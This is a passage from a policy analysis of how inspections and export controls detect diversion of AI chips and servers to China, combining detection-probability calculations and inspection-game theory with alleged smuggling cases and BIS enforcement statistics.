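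Most of the 6,000 servers may be where they should be. The calculation also measures only the risk between delivery and the first check, although an owner could sell a server the week after that check.

### The chance of a visit in time

For a second illustration, suppose inspectors visit a data centre at random, on average once every T days, and a visit is equally likely on any day, however recent the last one was. The chance that nobody comes on a given day is about 1 − 1/T. Multiplying these daily chances over a diversion lasting t days gives the chance that nobody comes during it, which is about e^(−t/T), where e is roughly 2.718. The chance of at least one visit is therefore about 1 − e^(−t/T).

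For a 14-day diversion, this gives a chance of detection of about 7.5% if visits come every 180 days on average, and 37% if they come every 30 days. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA calls a 90% chance of detection "high" and a 20% chance "low" for planning how much material to sample. Reaching 20% here would take a visit about every 63 days, and reaching 90% would take one about every six days, or 60 a year at a single site.

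A regular schedule does slightly better against a diverter who doesn't know the dates of the visits. With a visit every 30 days, the chance that one falls within a two-week diversion is 14/30, or 47%. But a diverter who knows the schedule can start the day after a visit and finish two weeks before the next one, which reduces the chance to zero.

Inspectors can test whether their visits are as random as the formula assumes. If they are, the intervals between visits to the same site should follow an exponential distribution. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes a scheduling method that rejects a plan if the intervals differ too much from that distribution.

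### Checking a sample

A visit helps only if the inspector notices that something is wrong. In the third illustration, 50 of a data centre's 500 servers are missing, and the inspector looks for 20 of the 500, chosen at random. The chance that the first is present is 450/500, the chance that the second is also present is 449/499, and so on. Multiplying all 20 fractions gives about a 12% chance that every server checked is present, so the inspector has an 88% chance of discovering at least one missing server. If only five servers are missing, that chance drops to 19%.

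Now suppose the operator has put replicas in the 50 empty places, as defendants in one smuggling case allegedly did, and the inspector recognises a replica one time in five. Each server in the sample then has a 2% chance of exposing the fraud, and the chance for the whole visit falls to about 33%. The inspector would have to examine roughly 100 servers to get back to 88%, compared with 20 using a test that identifies every replica.

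Combining the second and third illustrations is more realistic. If visits come every 30 days on average and the 50 servers disappear at the start of the fortnight, the chance of catching the diversion in time is 34% if the racks are left empty and 14% if they are filled with replicas.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could sample chips without site visits by picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby U.S. embassy or similar office. The deadline is short because a diverter with more time could bring the chips back from abroad. The IAEA lists a similar trick, in which a country borrows material from another site during an inspection.

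Avellar and Grunewald argue that these requests would add only a small fraction to the number of chips that data centres already replace. They cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 4,000 chips in 500 servers would replace 18 a year, so a single request for 20 would more than double that year's total. Temporarily removing 20 of the 4,000 chips is still a modest burden, but requests small enough to be a small fraction of normal replacements would catch few diverters.

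### Why announced dates help the diverter

Economists and mathematicians study these problems as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may want to cheat. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, including cases in which the person being inspected supplies false data.

Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, considers a plant where inspectors take a full inventory at the beginning and end of each year and can make one visit in between. The operator wants to delay the discovery of a diversion for as long as possible. If the visit always takes place at midyear, the operator can start just afterwards and go undetected for six months. Any other fixed date leaves an even longer interval on one side. With the best random schedule, the expected delay is about 37% of the year,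 or roughly 135 days. This shortens the delay by nearly seven weeks without an extra visit, but 135 days is still far too long when a diversion takes only 14 days.

Krieger assumes that the operator will cheat and that the next inspection will detect it. The model in von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) is better suited to deterrence because the operator can choose to comply. The inspector has a limited number of visits, the operator can count them, and a visit reveals only a violation committed in the same period. This last assumption is too pessimistic if removed servers leave empty racks, but more reasonable if the operator can hide the loss before the next visit.

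If inspectors have three visits in twelve months and the only punishment for cheating is that the game ends, their best plan is to make every combination of three months equally likely. An operator who cheats once then has a 75% chance of success. Under von Stengel's formula, a penalty equal to the gain from successful cheating lowers the operator's expected gain to 55% of that amount, and a penalty ten times as large lowers it to about 5%.

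The inspector does better still by publicly committing to the random plan while keeping the dates secret. In the model, the operator then obeys the rules as long as any visits remain. Without that commitment, the operator might expect the inspector to skip visits to save money once everyone seemed to be complying.

An operator who knows that the inspector has only three visits a year can cheat safely after the third, which might come in August. An agency can avoid this by keeping the number secret or by scheduling each visit independently, so that no visit is known to be the last. Independent scheduling makes staffing harder because some years will have many more visits than others.

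Unannounced visits can still be predictable. U.S. nursing homes do not know the date of their next inspection, but the law requires one at least every 15 months. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that 74% of inspections came 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. Using payroll data and patient records, they also found that the homes made less effort just after an inspection and more as the next approached. Patients were more likely to die when effort was low.

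Gandhi and colleagues used these patterns to model how the homes would respond to other inspection schedules. In the model, fully unpredictable visits had the same benefit as 10% more inspections, but regulators had 2.7% less information about the homes in an average week. The benefit could be larger for chips, since a nursing home can hire more staff before the next inspection but a smuggler can't easily bring back a server from China. On the other hand, nursing homes expect to be inspected for as long as they operate, while a shell company may not.

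Inspectors also visit to gather information, and a regular schedule can be better for that. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, argue that a visit soon after the last one usually reveals little, because not much has had time to change. When the regulator cares about both information and incentives, the best policy in their model leaves a firm alone for a fixed period after an inspection and then makes visits random. The model assumes that firms care about their reputation and that quality changes gradually, but a data centre can lose 50 servers in a night, so even a month without inspections would be risky.

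Inspectors can also carry out checks in response to events. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside reviews of AI developers, suggests combining regular reviews with extra ones after important changes. For chips, the trigger could be a new owner, a large new customer or a sudden drop in power use. The paper warns that reviewers and developers may disagree about whether an event justifies a review. Smugglers will not report the most important event, which is a more serious problem for export controls.

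### Independence and honest inspectors

All these calculations assume that one failure does not make another more likely. Suppose two checks each miss 30% of diversions. If they fail for unrelated reasons, only 9% of diversions get past both. If both rely on the same false inventory from the operator, the full 30% may get past both.

In the inspections that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the company sends its inventory and a map of its racks in advance, and the inspector compares the inventory with figures that BIS already holds. This comparison is essential because an inspector who picks 20 servers from the company's own list will never look for one the company left off. For the same reason, the sample should come from the supplier's shipping records.

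The formulas also assume that the inspector is honest and that nobody warns the operator. If the same inspector makes every visit to a site, and there is a one-in-five chance that the operator has bribed them, the chance of catching a 14-day diversion with monthly visits falls from 37% to 30%. Even daily visits could not raise it above 80%, because a bribed inspector would lie every time. Rotating inspectors would remove that limit, since the operator would have to bribe each of them.

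Advance warning of an inspection can undermine it as much as a bribe can. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that nursing homes mostly respond to the general risk of an inspection and do not know exact dates in advance. That is encouraging, but a stolen AI server may be valuable enough to justify paying for a tip-off.

### Stopping a shipment or learning what happened

Early checks can prevent a diversion. Before a shipment leaves, BIS can refuse a licence and customs can hold a crate, but they have to judge whether a diversion will happen. Avellar and Grunewald recommend screening customers more thoroughly before export, but note that this screening cannot serve as ongoing monitoring.

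Screening buyers before shipment can prevent diversion, but it also holds up honest buyers. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 buyers plan to divert their chips, and that a screen flags eight of them along with 5% of the honest buyers. It would flag about 58 buyers, about 50 of them honest. Before shipment, each false alarm delays a legitimate sale. After delivery, a false alarm leads to an investigation, but the customer can usually keep working.

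Late checks have better evidence because the servers have by then either arrived or gone missing. Their value depends on what officials can still do with the answer, which may include prosecuting the seller, warning other suppliers or refusing the next licence. The prospect of a late check can also deter diversion, as the inspection games show, if the buyer has something to lose.

If a customer buys regularly, a check that comes too late for one batch can still stop the next from shipping. A supplier could hold back each month's 1,000 servers until an inspector had verified the previous batch, so that no more than 1,000 delivered servers were ever unverified. This would be practical if verification took two weeks, but if it took six months, the customer would receive only two batches a year. Holding back shipments also wouldn't stop a shell company that wants a single batch and plans to disappear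 with it.

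## Where custody was lost in the smuggling cases

The 14-day diversion in these calculations was a guess, but court records give some dates. U.S. prosecutors allege that smugglers diverted about $510 million worth of AI servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The seller's auditors next checked for the customer's servers in August, and a federal inspector followed in December.

Much of the evidence in these cases has not been tested in court. An indictment is a formal accusation by a grand jury, and a criminal complaint needs only enough evidence to justify an arrest. A guilty plea is an admission, but only by the person or company that enters it. A few cases have reached sentencing. In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips illegally (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In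 AI Chip Export Scheme*).

Smugglers usually have to get past more than one safeguard. The table gives the main failure in each case.

| Case | Where custody failed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas relabelling, at least $160 million | False statements before export | One buyer and his company pleaded guilty; two other men pleaded not guilty |
| Singapore fraud cases | False statements before export | Alleged |
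| Earthmade, over $300 million | Rerouting in transit | Alleged |
| Malaysian seizures, 72 and 30 servers | Rerouting in transit | Servers seized; smuggling alleged |
| Taiwan, 74 servers | Removal after delivery | Alleged |
| Megaspeed | Removal after delivery, if the claims are true | Alleged; company on a U.S. trade blacklist |
| Super Micro, about $510 million in three weeks | Substitution before inspection | One man pleaded guilty, one pleaded not guilty, one is at large |

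### False statements before export

In the Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. Their pleas concern NVIDIA H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). The Wire China reports that this sum covers chips the ring exported or tried to export. It also reports that two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty and faced a jury trial in Houston.

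*Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025) gives the most precise dates. It is a BIS special agent's affidavit supporting the charge against Yuan, so its contents are allegations. According to Fox, the smugglers claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States, or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand, which would not have required a licence. On 14 March 2025, an unnamed Houston company arranged to collect a batch from a seller's distribution centre. By the next day the chips were in a New York warehouse, at the request of a logistics company based in China, so the seller's information about them was out of date after one day.

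Letting buyers collect their own chips is convenient, but it leaves the seller with no evidence of where the chips go after pickup. The seller could have closed this gap cheaply by delivering the chips itself to the site where the customer claimed it would use them. The customer would then have needed a real data centre there, or at least a convincing imitation.

The source of the money was another possible clue. The Department of Justice alleges that Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. A seller may see only a payment from an American account, but the buyer's bank can see who funded it. Comparing the seller's information with the bank's before delivery could have raised doubts about the stated customer.

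The export filings gave officials another chance to catch the smuggling. Fox describes filings from 12 March until at least 13 May 2025 in which a New York shipping company declared ordinary electronic parts that needed no licence, bound for an air freight site near Toronto's airport. The filings listed a Colorado company as the U.S. seller, but when agents went to its address, they found a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. Visiting in March might have stopped two months of shipments. But an official reading the filings then would have seen only ordinary parts going to Canada, and BIS can't visit every company that exports those.

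Agents discovered the scheme through a tip. On 10 May, they learned of pallets in a New Jersey warehouse, and two days later an undercover agent watched workers cover NVIDIA's labels with those of a brand that apparently does not exist. BIS stopped about $30 million worth of equipment from leaving the country. This was an especially good time to find the equipment, because the goods, the labels and some of the people involved were in one building.

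The people expecting the chips thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and offered him $1 million to return them. Before paying, they sent six inspectors, who opened every box and checked the contents against a list with photographs.

Most of the chips may still have got through. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the authorities seized about $50 million worth from Hao Global, which would leave more than two-thirds of the $160 million unseized. It also reports that Hsu's sentencing was set for 18 February 2026.

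A similar plan failed in another U.S. case. The Department of Justice alleges that three people began conspiring in May 2023 to buy servers in the names of Thai companies and send them to China. According to The Daily Signal, they tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million, and 600 of these contained restricted chips. The purchases seem to have collapsed by February 2024, and according to the complaint, NVIDIA and Super Micro alerted the authorities. So sellers can catch a false customer before anything ships. An enormous order from an unfamiliar buyer probably raises more suspicion than orders from a customer that starts small and grows.

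Singapore's police have charged four people and four companies with fraud. According to Outlook India, the accused allegedly told suppliers, including Dell and Super Micro, that companies in Singapore would be the end users of the servers. A visit before shipment could have shown whether those companies had a building with enough space and electricity for them.

The end-user statements were useful to prosecutors even if they were false, because fraud is an offence under Singapore's own law. Prosecutors have much less basis for a charge when a supplier accepts a vague order form and never asks who will use the servers.

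Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry announced on 13 November 2026 that it was also investigating Super Micro, a supplier, and complained that the company had given it only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive.

### Rerouting in transit

Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian company. According to Outlook India, prosecutors charged the owner, Greg Lui, in October 2026 with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers. They allege that he bought the servers with false end-user documents and shipped them to Malaysia and Singapore, and that the servers then went to Chinese buyers. One shipment of 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer based in China.

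That shipment is about 2.5% of the alleged total. If the others were of similar size, there were about 40 of them, each far below the 95 servers that correspond to BIS's threshold for remote computing. Someone checking them one at a time might have found nothing unusual. But the supplier would also have had about 39 chances to withhold the next batch until someone independent had seen the previous one running. In this case, an early check on a small shipment would have been much more useful than a thorough audit at the end.

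A signature on arrival would have been weaker evidence, because a buyer willing to falsify an end-user statement would presumably also sign a false receipt. Someone the buyer had not chosen, such as an engineer sent by the manufacturer to install the servers, would have to confirm the delivery.

Smugglers used this kind of route long before AI chips. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) describes how Super Micro sent computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai six times between 2001 and 2003. The company pleaded guilty in 2006 and paid $454,727 in fines and settlements to three federal agencies. The sentencing memo described the fines as enough to deter other companies. BIS had also accused the company of falsely stating on export declarations that it needed no licence. The settlement came about three and a half years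 after the last sale.

Fortune (2025) reports that U.S. authorities arrested four men in November 2025 over NVIDIA chips that allegedly travelled from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand to China. Each stop adds a set of papers, and an official in the last country may have no reason to compare the latest set with the first.

Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers during such a stop at Kuala Lumpur International Airport on 15 October 2026, Outlook India reports. The servers were worth about $12.1 million and had been declared as electronic components for re-export to another Asian country. Officials linked them to a suspected syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one that ended with the seizure of 72 servers in June. They have not disclosed where the October shipment came from or where it was going, so China is only a plausible guess as the destination.

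Malaysia's permit rule could not stop a falsely described shipment, so customs had to determine what was in the crates. The servers' serial numbers could then lead back to the manufacturer and its first customer. An inspection in Kuala Lumpur can therefore expose a false statement made months earlier in California or Taiwan, but only if the manufacturer kept a record of the serial numbers and the smugglers did not remove them.

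### Removal after delivery

In August 2026, Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 AI servers, worth roughly $40 million, into China. According to GZERO Media, the operation allegedly used forklifts and shipping containers. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had previously insisted that such servers were too big to smuggle. Their size makes them easier to find only if someone opens the container.

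According to ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*, Super Micro says its cooperation in the Taiwan investigation helped the authorities seize 50 servers, which it had sold to an authorised reseller and buyers had then obtained by deception. The 50 may or may not be among the 74. On this account, the first sale was legitimate and custody was lost at the resale, when Super Micro was no longer involved. Super Micro could have required the reseller to name each buyer and wait for approval before releasing the servers. A reseller might object to this because the manufacturer could then sell to those buyers directly.

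The claims about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, are far larger and much less certain. The Information, a technology news site, alleged that a network of companies in China and Singapore helped move about 240,000 NVIDIA chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. It linked Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, to that network. Outlook India notes that Reuters could not independently verify the allegations.

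The two figures imply a price of about $31,000 a chip, or $250,000 for a server with eight, which is close to the $280,000 a server in the Earthmade shipment. This is evidence only that the price is realistic, since a company that bought 240,000 chips and kept every one would have paid the same.

The Information also described a second route, in which Chinese customers used computing power in Southeast Asian data centres. The two routes may have looked much the same to NVIDIA, which would have seen a cloud company buying many chips. Large purchases were not suspicious in themselves because, as Reuters notes, companies in Singapore needed no licence before the November rule. To tell the two routes apart, someone would have had to count the working chips in Megaspeed's data centres and compare the total with its purchases.

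NVIDIA says it complied with U.S. law, and Huang has maintained that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips. GZERO Media reports that Megaspeed joined NVIDIA's cloud partner programme in 2023, which gave it priority access to new products. NVIDIA put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list in June 2025, after the Commerce Department questioned whether one of its executives had violated export controls. GZERO Media also reports an allegation that some of Megaspeed's servers ended up at a technology company in Shanghai.

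In late November 2026, the U.S. government added Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries to a trade blacklist, which essentially blocks shipments to them. This was an administrative decision, and no court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips. The blacklisting came about 17 months after NVIDIA stopped selling to the company. NVIDIA's internal list did not bind other sellers, so one of them could in principle have supplied Megaspeed in the meantime. Reuters reports that the authorities had been investigating for more than two years by the time of the blacklisting. When a company under investigation is still buying chips, a quick inventory early on may be more useful than a complete case at the end.

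### Replicas in the warehouse

The Supermicro case shows what can happen when inspectors do visit. In March 2026, U.S. prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors have not charged the company. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) describes the alleged conduct as a breach of the company's policies.

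Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He has admitted taking part, but his plea does not prove every date and sum in the indictment, or the guilt of the others. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, he is due to be sentenced in September 2027, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains a fugitive. Liaw's trial was to begin in November 2026, but Patel (2026) reports in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that it has been postponed to March 2027.

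In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia ordered servers and posed as their end user. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and sent them through its own facilities in Taiwan. After delivery, a logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that the company was Thai and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

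The first serious chance to stop the scheme came in late 2024. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance staff had put shipments on hold and begun an audit because the customer was buying so much. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds removed. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though the customer had enough data-centre space.

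The compliance team apparently asked the right question some months before the largest known diversion. A call to the landlord or a visit to the building could have answered it. Placing a hold on the servers was also right, since it kept them in the company's possession until someone had an answer. According to prosecutors, the hold failed because people who wanted the sale could lift it.

In January 2025, the government announced new AI export restrictions that were to start on 13 May. Gerut reports that Liaw wrote to an executive of the customer, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The $510 million diversion took place in the weeks around that date. Servers in the Taiwanese, Malaysian and Earthmade cases cost between about $280,000 and $540,000 each, so $510 million would have bought roughly 950 to 1,800 of them. Because the deadline had been public for months, officials could have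 planned extra checks for a likely rush to beat it.

The next audit came in August 2025, at least 11 weeks after those servers had allegedly gone. Prosecutors allege that Sun and Chang filled the customer's warehouses with replicas that did not work. Gerut reports that Sun planned for about 100 workers and later told Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Scannell (2026) reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* that one auditor was enjoying entertainment at the customer's expense during the audit and received photographs and videos from Sun instead, so the replicas may not have needed to be very good.

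Liaw allegedly placed new orders within days. An audit that misses a deception can therefore do more harm than no audit, because it gives everyone at the company a reason to stop worrying. The count might have looked too low even if every unit had been real. At the prices in the other cases, 2,107 servers would have cost between $0.6 billion and $1.1 billion, less than half of what the customer eventually bought. Some of those purchases may have come after August, or the customer may have claimed to keep other servers elsewhere, but an auditor with the sales records could have asked where the rest were.

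In December 2025, more than six months after the large spring shipments, BIS sent an officer to carry out a post-shipment verification, an inspection after delivery. Prosecutors allege that Sun and a broker again prepared replicas, and that Sun gave the officer a false identity and made false statements. Surveillance cameras had recorded the preparations. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection, which does not establish whether the officer was deceived. They obtained the indictment three months later.

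By December, even a perfect inspection could only have prevented further sales. The inspector, like the auditors in August, should have asked why a company that had bought servers for its own use was keeping them in boxes. A buyer can have good reasons, such as a delay in connecting the electricity. The inspector could then choose a few boxes, have the servers switched on and run a calculation on them, which is impossible on a non-working replica. If the building had no suitable power supply, the supplier could delay the next order.

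The choice of inspector matters too. GZERO Media reports that NVIDIA requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use them and to take part in inspections. But NVIDIA and Super Micro often leave these checks to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. An outside auditor paid the same whatever the result would cost a tiny fraction of a $510 million sale.

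### Which cases come to light

These cases are a poor guide to how often each kind of failure happens. If smugglers reroute 100 shipments in transit and remove another 100 from data centres, and customs officers open one crate in ten while inspectors revisit one data centre in a hundred, they will discover about ten reroutings and one removal. Transit will look like the weaker point, although both methods were equally common and removal was much less likely to be discovered.

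The known cases also overrepresent schemes that left a lot of evidence. In the Texas case, agents received information about the pallets and found people working on them. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors have text messages and video, and the alleged plan for the August audit involved about 100 workers, any of whom could have talked. A reseller who quietly sells eight servers and never faces an audit would leave less evidence, because he does not need replicas or workers to set them up.

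Successful checks are hard to count for a similar reason. After the failed order for 750 servers, an NVIDIA spokesperson told The Daily Signal that the complaint showed "our due diligence process works well". The complaint is good evidence that the process worked once, but a buyer the process wrongly approved would not appear in it. A seller that turns away a suspicious customer may also never tell anyone.

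The sums can't be added together because the $510 million in the Super Micro case is part of the $2.5 billion. Some of the Singapore charges also concern equipment from the same company, so two countries may be investigating the same servers. There are also few cases. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers five American prosecutions, and GZERO Media counts roughly six.

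The record is also always out of date. Ten months passed between the large Super Micro shipments and the public charges. With a similar delay, a diversion in November 2026, as smugglers adapted to the new rule, would not become public until about September 2027.

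## How many exports are checked and how many chips are diverted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In an end-use check, like the one Super Micro's customer faced in December 2025, an official visits a foreign company to confirm that it is genuine, has the goods and uses them as agreed. The 1,840 checks covered everything BIS controls, from firearms to chips.

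Only 54 of these checks were pre-licence checks, which BIS makes before it decides on an application. The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so it visited the buyer before deciding in roughly one case in 565. Many applicants sell to buyers BIS already knows, so it doesn't need to visit every buyer. But BIS can make a pre-licence check only when someone applies for a licence, and most sales to Thailand or Malaysia did not need one until November 2026. BIS can now visit buyers there before the chips leave, if it has the staff.

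BIS may also have time for more pre-licence checks. It took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, up from 38 days in 2023, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). A visit could fit into two months. There were only 54 pre-licence checks, so they evidently don't explain most of the increase in processing time.

### Results and delays

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) gives results for 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 of them favourable and 38 unfavourable, meaning there were signs of a violation. It rated the other 94 unverified because the officer could not complete the check, for instance when the company refused to cooperate or nobody could find it.

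BIS argues that a bad result in almost 20% of these checks shows that the checks work. They did identify suspicious buyers, and it helps to know that an address is empty before the next sale. But in most of the bad results, the officer never established what had happened to the goods. The 20% is also a poor estimate of how often exports are diverted. BIS chooses shipments that look risky, which raises the figure, but an officer deceived by replicas would record a favourable result, which would lower it.

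The delay between delivery and visit can be very long, though the audit gives no average. When choosing what to check, one BIS specialist looked for shipments that were 12 months old and another went back as far as five years; BIS's guidelines set no limit on a shipment's age. Even 12 months is 26 times as long as the 14-day diversion used in the earlier calculations. After five years, an inspector may also find that the owner has legitimately retired the chips.

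BIS can also be slow to act after a visit. Its staff are supposed to put a company on an internal watch list within days of closing an unverified check, so that its next licence application gets more scrutiny. Of the 94 unverified cases, they did so promptly in 26 and took more than a year in 23, with a longest delay of 706 days. In 15 cases they had not added the company at all. BIS blamed the heavy workload from sanctions on Russia. This delay may be the easiest to fix, because the officer has already made the trip.

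Specialists chose the shipments by searching millions of records, largely by hand. Most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not know about or use the agency's main guidelines for choosing high-risk cases. Adding inspectors would help less if specialists still chose shipments this way.

### Checks in China

A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), counts the post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong. The last column is calculated from its figures.

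| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,638 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,607 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,636 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,013 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,266 |

The last column makes coverage look worse than it is. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most U.S. exports fall outside its jurisdiction and many, such as farm products, pose little risk. A fairer comparison would count only high-risk exports. But the 642 verifications overstate the work done, since BIS never carried out 23 of them. It left another 76 open past its own deadlines, half of them for more than a year. BIS managers learned of this only through the audit.

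Verifications nearly quadrupled in fiscal year 2023, which began on 1 October 2022. That month, BIS adopted a policy for host governments that prevent checks. If a government does not allow a check within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS starts the process of adding the company it wanted to check to the Unverified List. Companies on this list cannot receive goods under licence exceptions and must give their suppliers a signed statement for shipments that need no licence. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List, whose members generally need a licence to receive U.S. goods.

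The policy gave China's government a reason to cooperate, because refusing would hurt Chinese companies. It probably explains part of the increase, although China also lifted its pandemic restrictions during that fiscal year. The law firm Diaz Trade Law describes the 60-day period after a company is added to the Unverified List as current practice, so the policy probably still applied in December 2026.

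The two periods add up to 120 days, more than eight times as long as a 14-day diversion, so they protect future sales much better than the shipment BIS wanted to inspect. The policy also works only if officials act on it. The Russia audit found that none of the 29 unverified checks in fiscal year 2022, and only eight of 65 the following year, led to a place on the Unverified List. Listing was optional in those cases, but specialists admitted they should have nominated the companies in 19 of them.

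### The officers and the budget

In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 export control officers abroad, who carried out most of its end-use checks. Two agents based in the United States travelled to countries the officers did not cover. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that a lack of money had limited checks even in countries known to tranship semiconductors to Russia.

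BIS did grow before then, from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office. But more than half of the additional positions went to a new office that protects U.S. communications technology from foreign adversaries. GAO also found that BIS had made no long-term staffing plan since 2016.

For fiscal year 2027, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler asked Congress to increase the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65 (testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The total request is $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

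Congress may approve less than the administration requests. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that the administration asked for $303 million for fiscal year 2026. BIS got $235 million, according to Torres' *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026).

Officers stationed abroad made about 88% of the checks in fiscal year 2025, or roughly 1,620. If 25 officers did that work, each made about 65 checks, and 40 more officers could add 2,600 a year. BIS could then make about 4,400 checks a year. If it made no other checks, it could visit 74 sites every six days, the frequency needed to catch 90% of 14-day diversions. Even the full request would therefore pay for frequent visits to only a limited number of high-risk data centres, with much less frequent visits to the rest.

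The inspector general recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, arguing that a target would encourage its staff to rush. That concern is reasonable, since a hurried inspector is easier to deceive with replicas. But without an estimate, Congress has no good way to judge whether 65 officers abroad are enough.

### Nearly 900,000 approved chips

The House data on approvals for Chinese companies cover both NVIDIA and AMD chips. They count approved chips, so the number shipped may be lower. Nearly 900,000 chips would fill about 112,000 eight-chip servers.

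The work of checking the chips depends mainly on how many sites they go to. If they went to data centres with 10,000 chips each, there would be 90 sites, and the 174 verifications BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024 would be enough to check each site almost twice. If each site received 500 chips, there would be 1,800 sites, about the number of checks BIS does worldwide in a year for all products. BIS could reduce its work by approving fewer, larger sites, but a dishonest operator of a larger site would have more chips to sell.

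### Checks by the seller

Manufacturers often leave their own inspections to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell. Manufacturers have a similar conflict of interest, although a criminal case can cost them far more than one sale earns.

Sellers also inspect for reasons unrelated to export controls. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, cites a press report about a broker arranging a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. Because of the order's size, NVIDIA required an on-site inspection to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI includes the 2,400 chips in its list of diversions, so the inspection apparently did not stop the deal. An engineer checking the cooling and cables may not check who owns the building.

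Advance notice also weakens inspections. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen relayed a press report that smugglers who learned of a coming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already sent to China and put them on other machines. A salesperson who compared the labels with the invoice would find that they matched.

A seller's count can still be useful. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips by November 2025, while NVIDIA's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so might have been in storage, in transit or lawfully resold. But a difference that large should have prompted someone to look for them, and an outside inspector would have had less reason than NVIDIA to accept a convenient explanation. In October 2026, *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is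 Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) reported that U.S. officials had identified gaps in NVIDIA's checks on smuggling.

Government inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. In a report on firearms exports, GAO found that Commerce Department staff who promote U.S. exports sometimes also make end-use checks for BIS. The same person might introduce an American company to a foreign distributor and later have to decide whether that distributor is trustworthy.

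### Estimates of diverted chips

In an early estimate published in June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of about 140,000 (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests*, 2025).

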